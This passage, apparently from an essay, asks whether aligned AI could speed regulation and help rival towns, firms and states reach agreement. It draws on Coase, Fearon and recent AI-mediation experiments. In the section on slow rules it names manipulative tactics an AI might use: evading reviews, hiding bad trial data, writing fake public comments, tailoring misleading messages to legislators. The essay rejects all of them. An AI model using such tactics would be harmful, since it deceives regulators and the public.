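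These public positions are closer than they seem, since none of the three executives proposed that AI should govern. Amodei's distinction is useful, but approving a drug involves both sides of it. Estimating how many patients a side effect will harm is a task, and an AI may do it better than any official. Deciding how much harm to accept in exchange for a cure is a judgement about values, and people can hold an elected government responsible for it.

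Leaving that judgement to people would add little time if they made only the final decision. Two weeks for a human panel would be less than 1% of the 5.3-year project in the earlier table. The delay would grow quickly if officials also had to approve every experiment and change of dose.

A larger problem would be the number of decisions. Companies launched 79 new medicines worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute. Ten times as many would be about three every working day, so officials would have to rely heavily on AI summaries. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a world in which people no longer understand the systems that run it. A regulator who signed three approvals a day without understanding them would have only formal control. Independent AI reviewers, competing summaries and detailed human checks of randomly chosen cases would help, but the government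 might also have to hire many more reviewers or accept fewer approvals.

### What an aligned system could do about a slow rule

Aligned AI could legitimately do a great deal of work for both the applicant and the regulator. For the applicant, it could prepare a complete application, run extra analyses before the regulator asked for them, and point out weaknesses in its own evidence. AI could also help the regulator's staff check the application, provided the regulator chose and controlled the system they used.

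If the rule itself were the problem, the AI could show the harm the rule caused and suggest a small trial of a replacement. The trial could follow the model of Utah's Office of AI Policy, which lifts particular rules for 12 months at a time to gather evidence before the state makes permanent policy. The office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry.

The system could not split a large power project into small pieces to avoid an environmental review, leave out an unfavourable trial or write thousands of public comments under invented names. It also could not send each legislator a different misleading message tailored to their fears. A reasonable test is whether its method would still work if everyone affected knew about it. An accurate estimate of a rule's cost would pass this test, but the invented comments would not, because they depend on people believing that their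 neighbours wrote them.

Moving a trial to another country is a harder case. Amodei suggests that AI might help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. If the volunteers understood the risks and the country had openly chosen simpler rules, the trial could produce good evidence that other regulators could accept or reject. But if a company chose the country because its patients had no other access to medical care, their consent would mean much less. An aligned AI could offer those patients ordinary treatment whether or not they joined, so they could refuse the trial and still get care.

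## Whether aligned AI could help rival groups reach agreement

A town that turns down a power plant may be acting reasonably, because its residents would live with the noise while people elsewhere used the electricity. Even if the town and the power company each had an aligned AI adviser that did its job perfectly, the two sides could still disagree. The dispute would end only if someone found terms that both sides preferred to continuing it.

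### What cheaper bargaining could achieve

The economist Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), argued that such terms usually exist and that people would reach them if bargaining cost nothing. In his example, cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means forgoing that $3. The law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

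Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, explain what they want, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. AI could do most of this work. Suppose a factory and 2,000 nearby households would together gain $1 million by agreeing on a way to reduce smoke. If it cost $600 to negotiate with each household, the talks would cost $1.2 million, more than the agreement would gain them, so nobody would start. If AI reduced the cost to $5 per household, the talks would cost $10,000.

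Easier negotiation would help less when a project needs everyone's consent. If a railway has to buy land from 200 owners, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is only 13%. The last owner to sign could also demand most of the railway's profit. An AI could plan several routes at once, so no single owner could block the line.

Coase's result is about the total value of what people produce, not fairness. A farmer who has to pay his neighbour to keep fewer cattle is poorer than one the law protects, and a farmer with no money can't make an offer. So even if AI made every negotiation free, how widely abundance was shared would still depend partly on who started with which rights.

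### Why rational rivals sometimes fight

Wars cost much more than stray cattle, so both sides have a stronger reason to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

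If both were certain of winning, however, each would value war at $80 and refuse to accept less. No division of $100 gives $80 to both. More generally, suppose state A thinks it would win with probability p, state B thinks it would win with probability r, and war would cost them c_A and c_B as shares of the prize. A settlement that both prefer exists only if:

p + r < 1 + c_A + c_B

With costs of 20% each, the two estimates can add up to as much as 140% before they rule out a deal.

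Fearon found three reasons why rational states might miss a deal:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff.
- **Inability to commit.** One side would gain by breaking the agreement later, so the other doesn't trust it.
- **Indivisible stakes.** The sides can't easily split the prize, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy.

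He considered the third reason the least convincing. States can compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. But a lottery only works if the loser accepts the result, so it also depends on commitment.

Fearon deliberately left out of his analysis leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought such cases very important in practice. An AI aligned with such a leader might give him accurate advice and still help him start a war.

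### An example in which better intelligence is not enough

Extending Fearon's example to three years shows which obstacle AI could remove. Suppose $100 is at stake each year, and a war in the first year would give the winner all $300. War again costs each side $20. At first, both states are sure they would win, so each values war at $280 and no split of the $300 would satisfy both.

Both states then get excellent AI advisers, which correctly conclude that each side has an even chance of winning a war. Each state now expects $130 from war (half of $300, minus $20), while an equal split every year would give it $150, so better intelligence has removed the first obstacle to agreement.

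Now suppose A's industry is growing faster, so that from the second year A would win a war 90% of the time. If B waited until then to fight for the remaining $200, it would expect to win $20 and spend $20, so A could take everything in the last two years without B resisting. Even if A gave B the whole $100 in the first year, B would get less than the $130 it expects from fighting immediately.

| Situation | Value of war to each side | Best peaceful offer B can rely on | Result |
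|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides certain of winning | $280 | At most $300, leaving A nothing | War |
| Even odds, binding promises | $130 | $150 from an equal split | Peace |
| A growing stronger, no binding promises | $130 | $100 | War |

In the last row, both advisers understand the situation perfectly, and A sincerely wants peace. B attacks anyway, because nothing would stop A from changing its mind.

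If B received the first year's $100, A could prevent this war with a reliable promise of slightly more than $30 afterwards, and would keep nearly $170. A could make the promise reliable by giving up control of the money before the shift in power, for example by handing it to a neutral country.

### What an aligned adviser could add

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests several ways advanced AI could enable deals that now fail. AI brokers could find trades that nobody has noticed. Inspection systems could check whether a country was keeping its word without exposing its other secrets. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, for instance, but they have no reliable way to check that nobody is making them.

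AI would help most where rivals disagree because of wishful thinking or because the problem is complicated. Disagreements caused by secrets would be harder to resolve. An adviser aligned with one government would normally keep that government's secrets, and revealing a new weapon might help the enemy defend against it. Two rivals could let a neutral AI examine both sides' secret data and announce only the odds of victory, but they would have to trust the people who built and ran it.

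In the three-year example, better inspection would let B see at once that A had broken its promise, but this would help little if B was already too weak to respond. Inspection prevents war only if the agreement also gives someone the power to punish a violation.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on AI mediation. The experiment tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The experiment did not involve threats or money.

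Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions based on their criticisms.

In 75 other groups, one member acted as mediator and was offered a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

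On a scale where 100 means that everyone is on the same side, agreement within the main groups rose by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in groups that only read one another's opinions. The AI also took minority views into account. People in the minority made up 29% of members on average, and the AI gave their views a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

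When 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine issues in groups, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, about which many people had firm opinions, did not change.

These results show that AI can help people describe what they have in common, which often comes before a deal. But the participants only had to agree with a statement. They didn't have to give up land or pay higher bills, and nobody could cheat afterwards. The process may also matter more than the mediator, because opinions converged similarly in rounds that human mediators won.

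### What researchers have found since

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) tried similar methods in a real conflict. From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked on joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final versions. This is remarkable during a war, although people who already work for peace are much easier to bring together than their governments. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

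AI has been most useful where people share a goal. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and all three earned a bonus if they unanimously chose the right candidate. An AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and questioned early agreement. With the AI, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without it. The members had no reason to bluff, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can help with the part of Fearon's information problem that makes diplomacy difficult.

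The results are weaker where interests conflict. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played an online seller arguing with a buyer over a refund and bad reviews. Talks broke down in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with an inexperienced human one. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting the gap between AI and no mediator would take about 800 disputes per group. The AI did calm the sellers down, and it suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. But the buyer was always another AI, so the experiment can't show how two angry people would behave.

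In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 of real money among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they did not contribute more equally. It also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. A mediator that people like and trust could influence the outcome without their noticing, which is a serious problem if one of the rivals chose the mediator.

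Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. A town that is still divided after a fair discussion has not necessarily failed if it has an accepted way to decide, such as a vote.

Time is another limit. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how US officials, doctors and patients spent 20 years agreeing on a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. AI can draft a compromise in seconds, but people still have to read it and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative to take part on their behalf. This would save time, though people might feel less bound by a deal they hadn't helped to make.

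### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Such measures probably reach the ballot mainly where opponents are well organised, so the result doesn't mean that nearly every American town would refuse a data centre.

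The burdens of a data centre fall largely on its neighbours, while most of its customers live elsewhere. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also mentioned pollution. Subsidies made some people angrier. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reported that the projected cost of a sales tax exemption for data centres in Texas is approaching $3.3 billion. A campaigner told her that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

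Coase's argument suggests that the companies should have offered to pay. They could probably afford it. If a one-gigawatt AI data centre earns $29 million a day, an estimate Duke cites, 1% of its revenue would be about $106 million a year, or $10,600 for each person in a town of 10,000.

It is uncertain whether such an offer would have changed the results, because the measures were about restrictions, not a price. Evidence from nuclear waste siting is mixed. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a possible site in Switzerland, whether they would accept a waste repository. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added a yearly payment to each resident, support fell to about 25%. Some people may have been willing to accept the repository as a public duty but not to sell their consent. In Sweden, the council of Östhammar approved a repository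 in 2020, after the nuclear industry agreed to invest in the area. The town already had a nuclear power station, so residents were used to the industry.

Few people see hosting a private data centre as a public duty, so offering money would undermine less goodwill than it did in Wolfenschiessen. Compensation would probably have worked best with voters who were worried about bills and taxes. A company could promise to pay for all new power lines and refund any rise in household bills, with money set aside in advance in case it broke the promise. An AI working for the town could check the figures and draft the contract. Residents who objected to losing farmland, or to outsiders making decisions for them, might still vote no.

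### Which disagreements can wait for better AI

Even if a superintelligence would be a better mediator than anything available now, some difficult negotiations may not be able to wait for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a problem can wait if later AI would solve it so quickly that work done now would hardly matter, as with searching for new drugs by hand, but not if the problem arrives before AI can help or the chance to solve it disappears first.

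They give three reasons why such a chance might disappear. Early rules set precedents, and the last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little change. Some work, such as negotiating a treaty or training officials, takes a long time. Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

Their example of the last reason is a promise between the United States and China that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's independence. A guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources is worth more to most people than a 20% chance of having everything. If the value of a share is the square root of its size, for example, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. This reason to share disappears once one country has won.

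The table applies the test to several obstacles to abundance.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing motors that use less copper | Mostly | Later AI could do the work much faster |
| Deciding who will own the leading AI systems | No | Owners will have more power to resist later |
| Setting up international inspections | No | Negotiating and training inspectors take years |
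| Choosing a site for a particular power plant | Usually | People can make a new offer next year |

The drawback of agreeing early is that people know less about what they are agreeing to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect only after a particular event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a rule could also include a review date.

A more basic weakness of the promise between the United States and China is Fearon's commitment problem. The winner would be strong enough to break its promise just when it had the most to gain from doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard. The countries would therefore need not only to make it early but also to keep enough independent power to enforce it, such as control of different parts of the chip supply chain.

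### Why separately aligned systems could sharpen a race

Two aligned AI systems serving different governments would not automatically cooperate. Each would look for advantages for its own government and warn it when the other was getting ahead. A company's AI adviser might report, accurately, that delaying a product for more safety tests would lose customers to a rival. Competition already pushes states and firms to reinvest, and better advice could make them respond to that pressure faster.

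Rapid growth would make the commitment problem worse by changing the balance of power more quickly. If two countries start equal and grow at 5% and 2% a year, the first takes about 24 years to become twice as large as the second. In Binder's comparison of a country that reinvests everything with one that reinvests half, the first becomes twice as large in about two years. The slower country would have far less time to build trust and more reason to strike early.

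Leaders would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours if everything had happened ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. AI advisers could examine more options in that time, but a president would still need to understand those options, and might hesitate to trust a reassuring message that the other side's AI had helped to write.

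Aligned AI could also make agreement easier. Each country's AI adviser would understand how much both countries could lose in a war and gain from peace. The economy might become many times larger, so accepting a slightly smaller share of it would be worthwhile if that made a country safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that governments could publish the rules their AI systems follow and let others verify them. If a country could confirm that its rival's AI would refuse to plan a surprise attack, it would have less to fear. But a government could change the rules later or secretly run a second system, so inspectors would need to monitor the computers that run the AI.

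Aligned AI would make peace easier if methods of verifying and enforcing agreements improved faster than the balance of power shifted. If industry and weapons improved faster than those methods, even honest and well-informed rivals could end up in a race that neither wanted.

### Evidence from real disputes

Courts and planning agencies could test AI mediation by randomly assigning real disputes, with the parties' consent, to an AI, a professional human mediator or the usual procedure. About 390 disputes in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the settlement rate from 50% to 60%. Researchers should check a year later whether the parties had kept their promises. They should also check whether poorer or less confident people had accepted worse terms.

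Towns could publish the offers they receive to host data centres and the results of the votes that follow. If towns with binding guarantees on electricity bills approved projects much more often than similar towns without guarantees, and still supported the projects several years later, bargaining would have overcome part of the resistance. If both kinds of town kept voting no, money would probably not be the main issue.

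Treaties are too rare to study with this kind of experiment. The most convincing evidence that AI can help rival states reach agreement would be a treaty limiting something each could gain from building secretly, with AI-assisted inspections that both accepted. The treaty would be tested once one side was clearly stronger and had a chance to break it.
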